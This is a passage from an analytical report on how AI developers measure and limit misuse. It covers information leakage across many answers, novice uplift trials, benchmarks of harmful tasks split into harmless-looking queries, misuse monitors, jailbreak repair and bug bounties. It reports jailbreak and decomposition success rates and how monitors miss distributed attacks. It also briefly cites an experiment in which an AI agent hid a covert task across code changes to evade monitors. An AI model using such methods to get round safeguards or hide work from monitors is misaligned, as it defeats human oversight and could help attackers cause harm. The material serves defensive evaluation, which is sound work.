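It passes a limit of 0.5 bits per answer. Now suppose the person gets 24 such answers, independent in the sense that each one rules out a quarter of whatever the others have left. Then

$$1024 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{24} \approx 1.03, \qquad 24 \times 0.415 \approx 10 \text{ bits}.$$

About one candidate remains, so the person has learned the secret even though every answer stayed within the limit. 24 answers at 0.5 bits each could leak up to 12 bits, more than the secret contains, so the limit gives no protection against someone who can ask 24 questions.

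To keep the total below 1 bit over 24 answers, the developer would need a limit of about 0.042 bits per answer, which lets each answer rule out no more than 3 percent of the candidates. The developer could meet this limit on average by withholding answers at random. If an answer leaks 0.415 bits, the developer could release it only one time in ten. Glukhov and colleagues show that ordinary users lose usefulness in the same proportion, so a teacher who asked the same question would also lose nine-tenths of the answer's value.

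When the factor $p_1$ is restored, the leakage from a single answer depends on how much the person already knows. The first answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 768 and leaks only 0.0005 bits. The last answer raises the chance from about 73 to 97 percent and leaks 0.4 bits. Both rule out a quarter of the remaining candidates, but the last answer is far more useful. A developer that considers only novices' starting beliefs could therefore set a limit that is much too loose for someone who has already collected most of the information elsewhere.

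Adding up the leakage of single answers can also badly underestimate the total. Suppose one answer contains an encrypted version of the secret and another contains the key. Either answer alone leaks nothing, so no grader could detect the leak by checking them separately, but together they leak all 10 bits. The $k\varepsilon$ part of the bound is zero here, and the dependence term accounts for all 10 bits.

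### Where real knowledge doesn't fit

The toy example works because someone has listed the candidates. For a real task, the developer has to list the harmful questions and the answers it wants to withhold, and anything missing from those lists counts as zero leakage. The attacker's starting beliefs are also hard to measure. If the attacker in a test is a language model, researchers can read off the probability it gives to each option, but a person usually has no such number ready.

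A larger problem is that a count of bits doesn't cover practical skill or critical judgement. Someone can know every step of a laboratory procedure and still be unable to carry it out. OpenAI asked seven experts with backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. The experts concluded that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement.

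Troubleshooting also fits badly, because the relevant question arises only after an experiment has failed. The answer might remove very little uncertainty about the overall method and still save a month of work. It might also be wrong, and the same experts found that some of the model's incorrect details could set semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

The definition also ignores saved labour. A proof follows from axioms already in the student's textbook, so writing it out would leak nothing to a perfect reasoner, but it would help the student. Similarly, a model that finds and organises published papers may reveal no secret fact but still save the user work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, found that the agent did better than earlier models on tasks that benefit from retrieving and analysing many sources, and thought this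 would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. OpenAI's experts thought the agent could reduce days of research to minutes.

A developer would therefore struggle to report real leakage in bits. It can more easily measure what people can do with the answers they collect, which OpenAI attempted with its novice test.

### The novice test behind "low"

The quiz experiment behind OpenAI's "low" rating, in which novices gained no significant uplift, had two stages. First, experienced red teamers without a biosafety background checked the method. A vendor then recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering fields outside biology. Everyone spent at least a day learning the product before taking two 60-minute quizzes, one on a toxin and one on a bacterium. They could use search engines and other resources for both quizzes, but had ChatGPT agent for only one. Each quiz had 10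 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Bacterium | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The intervals in the last column follow from the ones OpenAI published for each group, and they are wide. The toxin result is compatible with anything from a small loss from using the agent to a gain of 15 points, which would be a third of what people scored without it.

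OpenAI designed the test to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's $d$ of 0.6. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Conventionally, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. On these quizzes, 0.6 corresponds to roughly 14 to 16 percentage points. OpenAI ran one-sided tests of whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for the toxin and 0.99 for the bacterium.

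A p-value of 0.95 means that if the true effect were exactly 0.6, about 95 percent of such studies would find a difference at least as big as this one, and only about 5 percent would find one as small or smaller. For the bacterium, that second figure is about 1 percent. The p-value is not the probability that the effect is small, but OpenAI is right that these results are reasonable evidence against an effect as large as 0.6.

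The published figures imply a $d$ of about 0.26 for the toxin quiz, but a true effect of 0.5 could easily have produced that result, so these results are not evidence against a moderate effect. With groups of this size, even an ordinary test for any effect would miss a true effect of 0.3 more often than not. OpenAI would have needed about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. "No significant uplift" here means that the test found no large uplift, but a reader could easily take it to mean that there was no uplift worth worrying about.

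Averages may also hide large gains by a few people. On the toxin quiz, scores were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. Perhaps some participants got useful answers while others wasted their hour on refusals. But scores on the bacterium quiz were widely spread in both groups, so the narrow spread on the toxin quiz without the agent may have been unusual. Publishing the individual scores would help settle this.

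The test's strengths were that it used people instead of simulated attackers, compared them with people who had only a search engine, and used the product's web interface. It is still weak evidence about incremental leakage, because participants had an hour to answer 10 to 15 questions, or four to six minutes for each. In OpenAI's own threat model, an attacker probes the model for weeks or months. Someone who spent 20 hours a week for six weeks would have 120 times as long as the participants did, and could return to a topic from different directions, check answers against each other and look up whatever was missing.

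Participants also received the questions, whereas a novice making a real attempt has to work out what to ask. A model may help most with that step, but the comparison couldn't measure this help because both groups had the same list. The experts who tried the helpful-only version said that the real threat comes when a resourceful novice is willing to persist, and a one-hour quiz is too short to test persistence.

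### Whether GPT-5 had its own test

OpenAI reused this result for GPT-5 and reported no new trial with novices. The capability tests in the system card compare the model with experts on tasks such as fixing errors in laboratory protocols. These tests measure the model's knowledge rather than how much of it a novice could collect.

Two of the red-team campaigns come a little closer. In one, people with doctorates or studying for them tried to create harmful conversations with GPT-5's reasoning model and with the older o3, and judged GPT-5 safer 60 percent of the time. In the other, red teamers tried to score as high as possible on ten bioweapons rubrics. Scores for the two models were similar, though o3 often disclosed slightly more. Both campaigns compare GPT-5 with an older model rather than with no model, so they can't measure uplift.

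The argument for reusing the earlier result is decent. SecureBio found that, without safeguards, GPT-5 and o3 had broadly similar biological capabilities, and it had placed ChatGPT agent at roughly the o3 level on tasks that don't depend on combining many sources. If the models contain about the same amount of knowledge, novices might learn about the same amount from them.

But GPT-5 also answers differently, because OpenAI trained it to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as the policy allows instead of simply refusing. OpenAI reports that this made unsafe answers less severe and the model more helpful, which looks like a clear improvement for single answers. Yet it could increase incremental leakage rather than reduce it, because a person who used to get a refusal may now get a harmless piece of the answer. GPT-5 was also available through the API, where a program can send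 many questions automatically. Either change would have been a good reason to run the novice test again.

### Benchmarks of misuse spread over many queries

Brown and colleagues measured distributed misuse automatically. They define uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes using both a strong, safeguarded model and a weak model without safeguards, minus the share that the weak model completes alone. This is a version of the case in which the pieces come from several models.

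Brown and colleagues argue that most existing tests can't measure this uplift because their questions are either easy enough for a weak model to answer or too harmless for safeguarded models to refuse. Two Claude models refused less than 0.1 percent of the questions in one leading set about hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues therefore kept only questions that weak models got wrong, safeguarded models refused, and strong models with less strict safeguards could answer. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions.

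The table gives the share of the biology questions the attacker answered correctly by asking directly, by using the best jailbreak tested, and by splitting the task into separate, harmless-looking queries.

| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Split into separate queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
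| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 was the hardest of these models to jailbreak, but splitting the task still got about half of the questions answered. Its resistance to jailbreaks would have been a poor guide to how much it leaked incrementally. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most questions directly, and jailbreaks worked better on it than splitting did.

Splitting a task made the final answers less accurate on harmless questions that a model was willing to answer whole. This supports the view that the high scores come from getting around refusals rather than from better problem-solving.

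The benchmark is a limited measure of real harm. The questions are multiple choice, and choosing the right option is easier than coming up with it. If there are four options, guessing alone gets about 25 percent, so GPT-5's 50.6 percent overstates the uplift. The answer key came from agreement among several strong models, and laboratory experts had not checked it. Each attempt used at most 12 queries, far fewer than someone could make in a few weeks. The tested models are also old by now, so the figures shouldn't be applied to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

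The same researchers tested how well a monitor that saw one query at a time could tell harmful queries from harmless ones. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful query above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An off-the-shelf monitor scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. After training on similar examples, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Monitors that looked at many of a user's queries together did better, though attackers could still often evade them.

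Two papers from 2026 study more realistic misuse. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 24 real cyber campaigns, with the harmful signal spread over separate sessions that share no context. It includes the full sequence of fragments, a safety judge's verdict on each one, a record of what happened when the code ran in an isolated environment, and matched harmless sessions. The harmless sessions are needed to measure false alarms, because a monitor that flags everyone who works on network security would catch every attacker but have no practical use. Starting from real campaigns also reduces the risk that researchers will test only tasks that split neatly, although documented campaigns may differ from those that nobody noticed.

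*Magnet* (2026) proposes scoring what a user has become able to do over many sessions, separately from what the user claims to want. Claims about intent are easy to fake, for example by pretending to be a student with a class project. Accumulated capability is harder to fake because the attacker needs it. The score is meant for detection, but it also suits measurement because it is close to what a developer wants to know about leakage. However, it measures how much help a user has received rather than how dangerous they are, since a real student may accumulate the same capability as an attacker.

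### A test that would support the claim

A better leakage test would give people several weeks to work on a complete task and then grade everything they collected. Participants could open as many sessions as they liked, use several accounts, and keep answers from every source in one notebook. Graders would read each notebook without knowing which tools the participant used.

The grading should reflect whether someone could finish the task. Suppose a task has ten critical steps, and the model raises a person's chance of getting each one right from 80 to 90 percent. The average quiz score rises by only 10 points, but if the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right rises from about 11 to 35 percent. The developer should report both the average score and the chance of getting every step right, along with the best individual results, because the most capable participants may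 resemble a serious attacker more than the average one does.

Choosing the baseline requires care, because two companies' models might both supply the same missing piece. Each company could then truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would stop the attacker. Comparing four groups, with access to neither model, only the first, only the second, or both, would help separate these effects.

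| Group | What participants can use | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Search engines, books and papers | The starting point |
| Other AI | The same, plus other companies' public models | What is already available from AI elsewhere |
| Safeguarded model | The same, plus the developer's model as released | The uplift that this release adds |
| Unprotected model | The same, but with a helpful-only version of the developer's model | How much the safeguards hold back |

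Each group should include novices and people with relevant training. Before the trial, the developer should state the largest uplift it would tolerate. The trial should then test whether the measured uplift is convincingly below that limit. A small, noisy study would count against the developer, because wide confidence intervals would make it harder to show that the uplift is below the limit. If the trial only tested for a significant increase, noise would make a real increase easier to miss.

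Graders should also score the notebooks at several points, perhaps after an hour, a day, a week and six weeks. If the gap between the groups stops growing after the first week, a short test is probably enough for later models. If it is still growing at the end, the result is only a lower limit on what a more patient person could collect.

A trial on dangerous biology would produce the collection of information that the developer wants to prevent. The organisers could instead choose a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, write a mock policy that forbids help with it, and have the developer set its safeguards to enforce that policy. Participants could then do the practical work as well, so the trial would also measure the effects of skill and troubleshooting. The result would depend on how closely the mock task and policy resembled the real ones, so biosecurity experts would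 need to review both.

Such a trial would be too slow and expensive to run for every release. Automated tests like Brown and colleagues' are much cheaper, so a developer could run one alongside the human trial and repeat it for each new model. The developer would need to run a new human trial if the automated score rose markedly or if the model changed how it handled requests it used to refuse.

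## Limiting what leaks across many answers

A developer can limit incremental leakage by putting less detail into each answer or by tracking what each person has already received. Less detail makes the model less useful to everyone, and tracking requires keeping longer records of what people ask.

### Giving everyone less detail

Developers used to train models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. OpenAI argues that this works badly for dual-use topics, because a general answer may be safe even if a detailed one would help an attacker. A model with only these two options has to guess what the user intends. Safe completions avoid the guess by limiting what the answer may contain, whoever asks.

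This method helps against leakage because users should get no extra detail by falsely claiming to be students. If the model reliably withholds a certain kind of detail from everyone, no number of permitted answers will supply it. The method helps much less when the harm comes from combining general answers, since the model still gives those. The gains OpenAI reported for GPT-5 are for individual answers, so they don't show how much someone could assemble from fifty of them.

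Monitors can limit detail further. In biology, OpenAI uses them to block some dual-use help that the model isn't trained to withhold, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. A novice would probably find it hard to get that kind of help from a textbook.

Safeguards against leakage also hinder legitimate users. In SecureBio's tests, the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that it failed to allow rose from 1 to 4.7 percent. SecureBio also counts answers without substance as refusals, so the other 17.1 percent of the requests it thought should be refused got some real content. Leakage depends heavily on how much content those answers contained, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

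### Reading the whole conversation

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can detect when several harmless-looking requests serve one harmful goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how much this helps. Its data includes 582 artificial conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests for an AI agent, and 583 harmless conversations. The table shows results for four monitors that run on the same model, each allowed to flag at most 10 percent of the harmless conversations.

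| What the monitor reads and judges | Calls to the monitor | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | One per agent message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the tasks together | One per message | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's current action | One per agent message | 94.3% | 43.3% |
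| Quotes that a first model extracts from the conversation | Two per agent message | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Detection clearly improves when the monitor reads everything, but the last column shows weaker results for timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Blocking a harmful conversation early does prevent leakage, but a monitor that flags preparation will probably also flag honest people whose work starts the same way.

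The monitors also performed poorly on conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations, even when the agent had refused at the first harmful step. A developer may want to know about the request, but there is nothing left to block, and each flag can take up a reviewer's time.

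Reading more also takes more computation. If a monitor rereads the conversation so far after each of 70 equally long messages, it processes 2,485 messages' worth of text, about 35 times as much as if it read each message once. Storing intermediate results or running the monitor less often can reduce the computation, but less frequent checks give leakage more time to occur.

One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools' results, so real conversations may be harder to judge. Pramod and colleagues also warn that a good score is some evidence that a monitor will catch unintentional abuse, but not that it will catch someone trying to evade it.

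### Carrying context between conversations

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't catch the student who opens a new chat with the AI tutor for each hint. The simplest remedy is to check the account's most recent queries together, but a patient person's relevant questions may be too far apart for this to work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an alternative that scores every prompt and keeps only the most suspicious, up to 30 from a history of 10 to 400 prompts. A classifier then looks for a pattern among them.

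Suppose 20 of a person's 400 queries belong to a harmful task and are spread evenly. The latest 30 queries would contain one or two of them on average. A buffer of the 30 most suspicious queries could contain all 20, but only if each looked more suspicious than most of the person's other queries. The buffer therefore helps less when the harmful queries are harder to recognise individually.

Giving a monitor more context doesn't guarantee better detection. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a software project. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. The experiment involved a misbehaving model rather than a person, but a misuse monitor faces much the same problem.

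*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) extends the idea to several accounts. Its monitor groups sessions from different accounts and stores the most suspicious material from each group, so that several moderate signals can together trigger a review. In a test with ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the monitor caught 81.1 to 87.2 percent of attack campaigns and flagged 2.35 to 3.09 percent of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0 percent of campaigns, with a false positive rate of 2.72 percent.

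With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent, compared with 55 percent for the standard monitor at the same rate. That rate means about 400 false alarms among the test's 27,200 harmless conversations, more than the 272 harmful conversations in the test. The paper concludes that such monitoring helps but "does not solve" distributed cyber misuse.

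The most detailed account of a deployed system, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), concerns a different danger, that users may harm themselves or others. It describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In internal tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still responds badly.

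The summaries cover only those two areas, though OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The results may not carry over to those fields, because a person in distress often gives some sign of it, while someone collecting technical information can sound exactly like a researcher. The summaries also scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note about a virologist's intentions could affect many later answers.

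For cybersecurity, OpenAI already had automated systems that looked for unsafe patterns across conversations when it released GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and gave its monitors more context for high-risk users. It doesn't say how far back the monitors can look or how much more misuse they catch. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports Astra's refusal rate against cyber jailbreaks, which measures a different safeguard.

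### Treating some accounts differently

Astra also has a stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help the model would normally give. In biology, it covers a wider set of dual-use prompts than the standard boundary. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe completions on dual-use biology prompts under the stricter boundary and 0.970 under the standard one. The two scores were presumably judged under different rules, so the stricter setting may reduce leakage by far more than the difference suggests. OpenAI does not report how many harmless requests the model refuses under the stricter rules.

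A mistake under this approach does less harm than a mistaken ban. An honest researcher who is wrongly flagged loses some answers but keeps the account, and OpenAI may invite them to apply for trusted access. The developer can therefore act on weaker evidence, which matters because incremental leakage seldom produces a single message that clearly shows misuse. However, the restrictions apply only after someone looks suspicious, so a person who spreads the questions thinly enough keeps the ordinary settings throughout.

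Identity checks and vetted access instead start everyone on restricted settings and relax them for people who can show a legitimate need. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of test tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a software flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92 percent. Ordinary users therefore can't collect much of this material however many chats they open, and identity checks make it harder for one person to open several accounts.

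By the same figures, a defender without vetted access gets almost no help with these tasks, while a thief who takes over a vetted account gets nearly full help. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security, which makes such takeovers harder. Its biology programme is for vetted organisations, so it presumably excludes biologists who work alone.

### What a false-positive rate means for reviewers

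All the measures that single out accounts have to find a few malicious people among a very large number of honest ones. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a monitor has 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags an average of

$$1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \text{ malicious accounts and } 99{,}999 \times 0.001 \approx 100 \text{ honest ones}.$$

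That is about 111 honest accounts flagged for each malicious one, so a flagged account has less than a 1 percent chance of being malicious. These rates are invented, but they are far better than those in the experiments above. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a monitor with 95.6 percent recall and 10 percent false positives would raise more than 10,000 false alarms for each correct flag.

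For a service with 100 million accounts, the invented monitor would flag about 900 malicious accounts and 100,000 honest ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 16,800 hours, which is a year of full-time work for roughly nine people. The developer would need about a hundred reviewers if it repeated this every month and the monitor flagged a new set of honest accounts each time.

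Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the flags on honest accounts, they would act against 1,000 honest users, more than the 900 malicious ones the monitor had found. Human review therefore makes a flag safe to act on only if the reviewers are extremely accurate, which is difficult when each question they see is harmless on its own.

A second automated check could reduce the workload. If it also had 90 percent recall and passed only 1 percent of the honest accounts on to reviewers, they would see about 1.2 honest accounts for each malicious one, but overall recall would fall to 81 percent. These figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is probably wrong, because an honest virologist flagged by the first check is likely to be flagged by the second.

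The average false-positive rate can hide this problem. If virologists made up 0.1 percent of users, a monitor could flag every one of them and still have a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent. Developers should therefore report the rate separately for people who work in the sensitive field, since false positives will affect them most.

OpenAI reviews accounts in stages. Those that exceed a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that in-depth investigation is for a limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. That limit seems unavoidable given the number of accounts, but a human reviewer may never see someone who slowly collects harmless-looking answers. Stricter automatic settings are a more realistic response to weak signals, with human review kept for decisions that are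 hard to undo.

### What no single developer can see

Even a perfect monitor can't assess one person's answers together if they are spread across accounts that the developer can't link. Each account may look exactly like an honest user's, in which case a rule that refuses the person's requests would also refuse the honest user's. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that a service can't both refuse few honest users and protect robustly against repeated attempts unless it has some independent signal or constraint, such as a reliable way of linking accounts or permission that covers only a stated task. Better classifiers alone won't solve the problem, which is an argument for identity checks on the most dangerous capabilities.

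Under a customer's zero-retention agreement, the developer can check each exchange as it happens but keeps no copy, so it has little to compare later questions with. Technical choices can also make exchanges hard to link. OpenAI says that some requests to Astra through the API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor for misbehaviour by the model can't join them into a complete record. A monitor for misuse by users would presumably have the same problem.

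When a business using the API omits end-user identifiers, the developer sees thousands of people's questions mixed together under one account. The developer could miss one person's pattern of questions in the combined traffic, or find a pattern that no single person created.

A developer normally has no record of what someone learned from another company's model. Companies could share warnings about particular accounts, but they would have to match people across services, and a false alarm at one company could then lock an honest person out of all their models.

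### Privacy and the length of memory

Monitoring people across months requires keeping some record of what they asked, and nearly all of them will have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a "surveillance mechanism" and treat its false alarms as an ethical question. The objection to surveillance is stronger for AI models than for many other services, because people bring them medical worries, legal problems and unfinished work. Some may stop asking legitimate questions if they think an earlier one could count against them.

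Developers can respond to privacy concerns by keeping less information about users. OpenAI says its safety summaries are narrow in scope, kept for a limited time and used only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In its tests, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without them. This approach is reasonable for acute distress, but in biology OpenAI expects persistent probing to be the main route to severe harm, and a patient attacker could spread that probing out over time. Summaries that expire soon enough to reassure privacy critics may miss such an attacker.

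Keeping only suspicious prompts also reduces how much the developer stores. A buffer of 30 prompts from a history of 400 retains 7.5 percent of them, but those are the prompts that make the user look worst. A crime novelist who asked 370 questions about plot and 30 about poisons would look like a poisoner to anyone who read only the buffer. The developer could keep a running risk score and delete the text, but then a reviewer couldn't check whether the score was fair, and the novelist couldn't effectively appeal.

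Keeping user histories for longer may also reduce privacy mainly for ordinary users, who stay with one account and build up a long record. Careful attackers have a reason to use separate accounts and services that keep less data. The loss of privacy is easier to justify if the developer can show that longer histories catch serious misuse that shorter ones miss.

A developer could test how much account history its monitor needs by rerunning it on past cases of confirmed misuse with a day, a week, a month and six months of history. It would run the same comparison on a sample of honest accounts, including those of researchers in sensitive fields, and publish the detection and false-alarm rates for each length. If detection stopped improving beyond one month of history, the developer would have no good reason to keep the other five months.

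## Estimating exposure after release

For a jailbreak to cause harm, someone who intends harm has to get hold of it, use it for long enough before the developer fixes it, avoid a ban in the meantime, and then carry out the act. A developer that puts even rough numbers on these steps can see which of them its safety depends on.

### From a working jailbreak to harm

For one person with harmful intent, the chance of harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

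$$P(\text{harm}) = P(F)\,P(W \mid F)\,P(E \mid F, W)\,P(A \mid F, W, E).$$

Here $F$ means that the person finds or obtains a jailbreak, $W$ that it keeps working for as long as they need it, $E$ that they avoid a ban until they no longer need the jailbreak, and $A$ that they carry out the act.

| Link | Evidence that would help | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a jailbreak ($F$) | Hours of searching per find; prices of jailbreaks for sale | Many red-team results |
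| Working for long enough ($W$) | Time from first use to fix; length of the harmful task | The steps of its repair process and a rough length for the task |
| Escaping a ban ($E$) | Enforcement trials with realistic attackers | One two-day test |
| Carrying out the act ($A$) | Uplift trials; studies of practical skill | A quiz experiment with novices, and expert opinion |

Suppose the four probabilities are 20, 50, 13 and 5 percent. Their product is 0.00065, or about one in 1,500. If 100 such people act separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6 percent. If one of them posts the jailbreak where the others can find it, $P(F)$ rises to 1 and that chance rises to about 28 percent. Developers would probably also fix a public jailbreak sooner, which would lower $P(W \mid F)$ and reduce the chance somewhat.

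The conditions in the formula matter because the same people tend to do well at several steps. Someone skilled enough to find a jailbreak is probably better than average at avoiding a ban. Multiplying averages for all malicious users would therefore understate the risk.

In biology, the final step from information to harm gives some protection, because a person with good instructions still has to succeed in a laboratory. That step gives less protection in cybersecurity, where the model may carry out much of the attack itself.

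### How long a jailbreak keeps working

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described a "rapid remediation protocol" for jailbreaks found through a bug bounty, through social media and other outside sources, or among live user queries about biological risk. A dedicated team checks whether it can reproduce the attack, confirms that the safeguards missed it, and patches the automated systems. It may also update the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI adds that it retests after each fix.

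The remediation window starts before this process does, because an attacker can use a jailbreak before anyone reports it. If an attacker has used one for 30 days before the report and the team takes two days to fix it, the window is 32 days. Once the developer knows what the attack looks like, it can search stored conversations for earlier uses and measure how long the jailbreak was in use before the report. OpenAI's published steps don't include such a search. A search would miss some uses, because OpenAI keeps no copy of the model's output for customers with zero-retention agreements.

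OpenAI gives no repair time for a universal jailbreak in its cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or GPT-5.6, but the GPT-5.6 card allows a loose upper limit on repair time for some findings. Four private red-team organisations got access on June 3, 2026. OpenAI published the card on July 9 and says it had mitigated all of the organisations' findings before launch. Each repair therefore took at most about five weeks, though many may have taken far less.

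The only short repair time on record is for the agent-hijacking chain that CAISI reported, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. That is encouraging, but the chain depended partly on ordinary software vulnerabilities, which are often easier to fix completely than a weakness in a model's judgement. A more useful record would list every universal jailbreak reported since release, how the developer learned of it, when someone first used it, and when the fix took effect.

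### Judging a defence by how quickly it recovers

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of measuring speed of repair. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block whole classes of them after seeing a few examples.

To test this, they gave several defences examples of six kinds of successful attack and then measured how often further attacks got through. The best defence used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations of each kind of attack and trained an input filter on them. After one example of each kind, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same form, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the filter hadn't been trained on. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.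 Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The average success rate was 12 percent without them and about 1.3 percent with the full number.

This experiment measures speed in examples rather than hours. In a real repair, developers also need time to notice the attack, check the fix and release it. The experiment used GPT-4o and two small open models, which are now old, so its results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on current systems.

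Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise harmful output afterwards, even if it couldn't block it in time. They add that the approach suits threats in which a single failure does little harm. OpenAI's biological threat model fits this condition because it involves attackers using the model for weeks or months. Cybersecurity fits less well because an AI agent can take hundreds of steps without waiting for a person, so an attack might be over before anyone has read the first report.

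### Fixes that stop one form of an attack

The gap between 240 and 15 shows why a developer should test a fix on variants. An attack that used to work every time and now works one time in fifteen is still useful to someone who can retry without being banned. The loss of protection on variants also depends on the kind of fix. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, filters that looked for patterns in the text did nearly as well as the trained filter on the original attacks, but lost much more of their effect on variants. UK AISI expected that more red teaming of GPT-5.6 would turn up similar jailbreaks, even after OpenAI had worked on the reported ones, which suggests that the problem persists in current products.

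Repairing a jailbreak quickly gives little protection if attackers find a working variant even faster. If each repair takes five days and the attacker needs one day to find a new variant, the attacker has access five days out of six. If the repair takes one day and finding a variant takes ten, the attacker has access one day in eleven. Exposure therefore can't be estimated from a developer's repair time alone.

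*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests a way to measure how well patching works. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions and gives each one to a different tester. The testers then try to keep obtaining prohibited answers while the developer keeps patching. Jailbreaks may be rare during a test, so starting several testers from each one makes the estimate much less noisy.

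### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

A bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the questions to five and covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

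An ongoing programme is a clear improvement, since a bounty that closes after a few weeks misses any jailbreak found later. Asking fewer questions may also help, because a jailbreak can qualify before it covers the whole field. But participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so someone outside the programme who happens to find a jailbreak has less reason to report it there. None of these bounties covers cybersecurity, where UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

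The size of the reward matters because a finder could sell the jailbreak instead. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice attacker might pay. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so OpenAI's $50,000 reward is more than any one novice could pay. But a finder might earn more than that by selling the same jailbreak to several novices. A reward is also unlikely to attract someone who wants to use the jailbreak in their own attack.

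Bounties can still limit private use if honest researchers find the same jailbreaks independently. Suppose researchers who report what they find would take 60 days on average to discover a particular jailbreak, while attackers would take 540. If both groups search at a constant rate, attackers find it first one time in ten. When they do, they have a 79 percent chance of being able to use it for at least two weeks before a researcher finds it, and they can keep using it until it is fixed.

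This calculation assumes that researchers and attackers use the same methods to search for jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues similarly say that monitoring works best if most people who find jailbreaks are benevolent and use methods like those of malicious actors. If attackers use a method that no researcher tries, the jailbreak could stay private indefinitely. The developer would then have to detect the harmful conversations or the person behind them.

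### What the ban test leaves open

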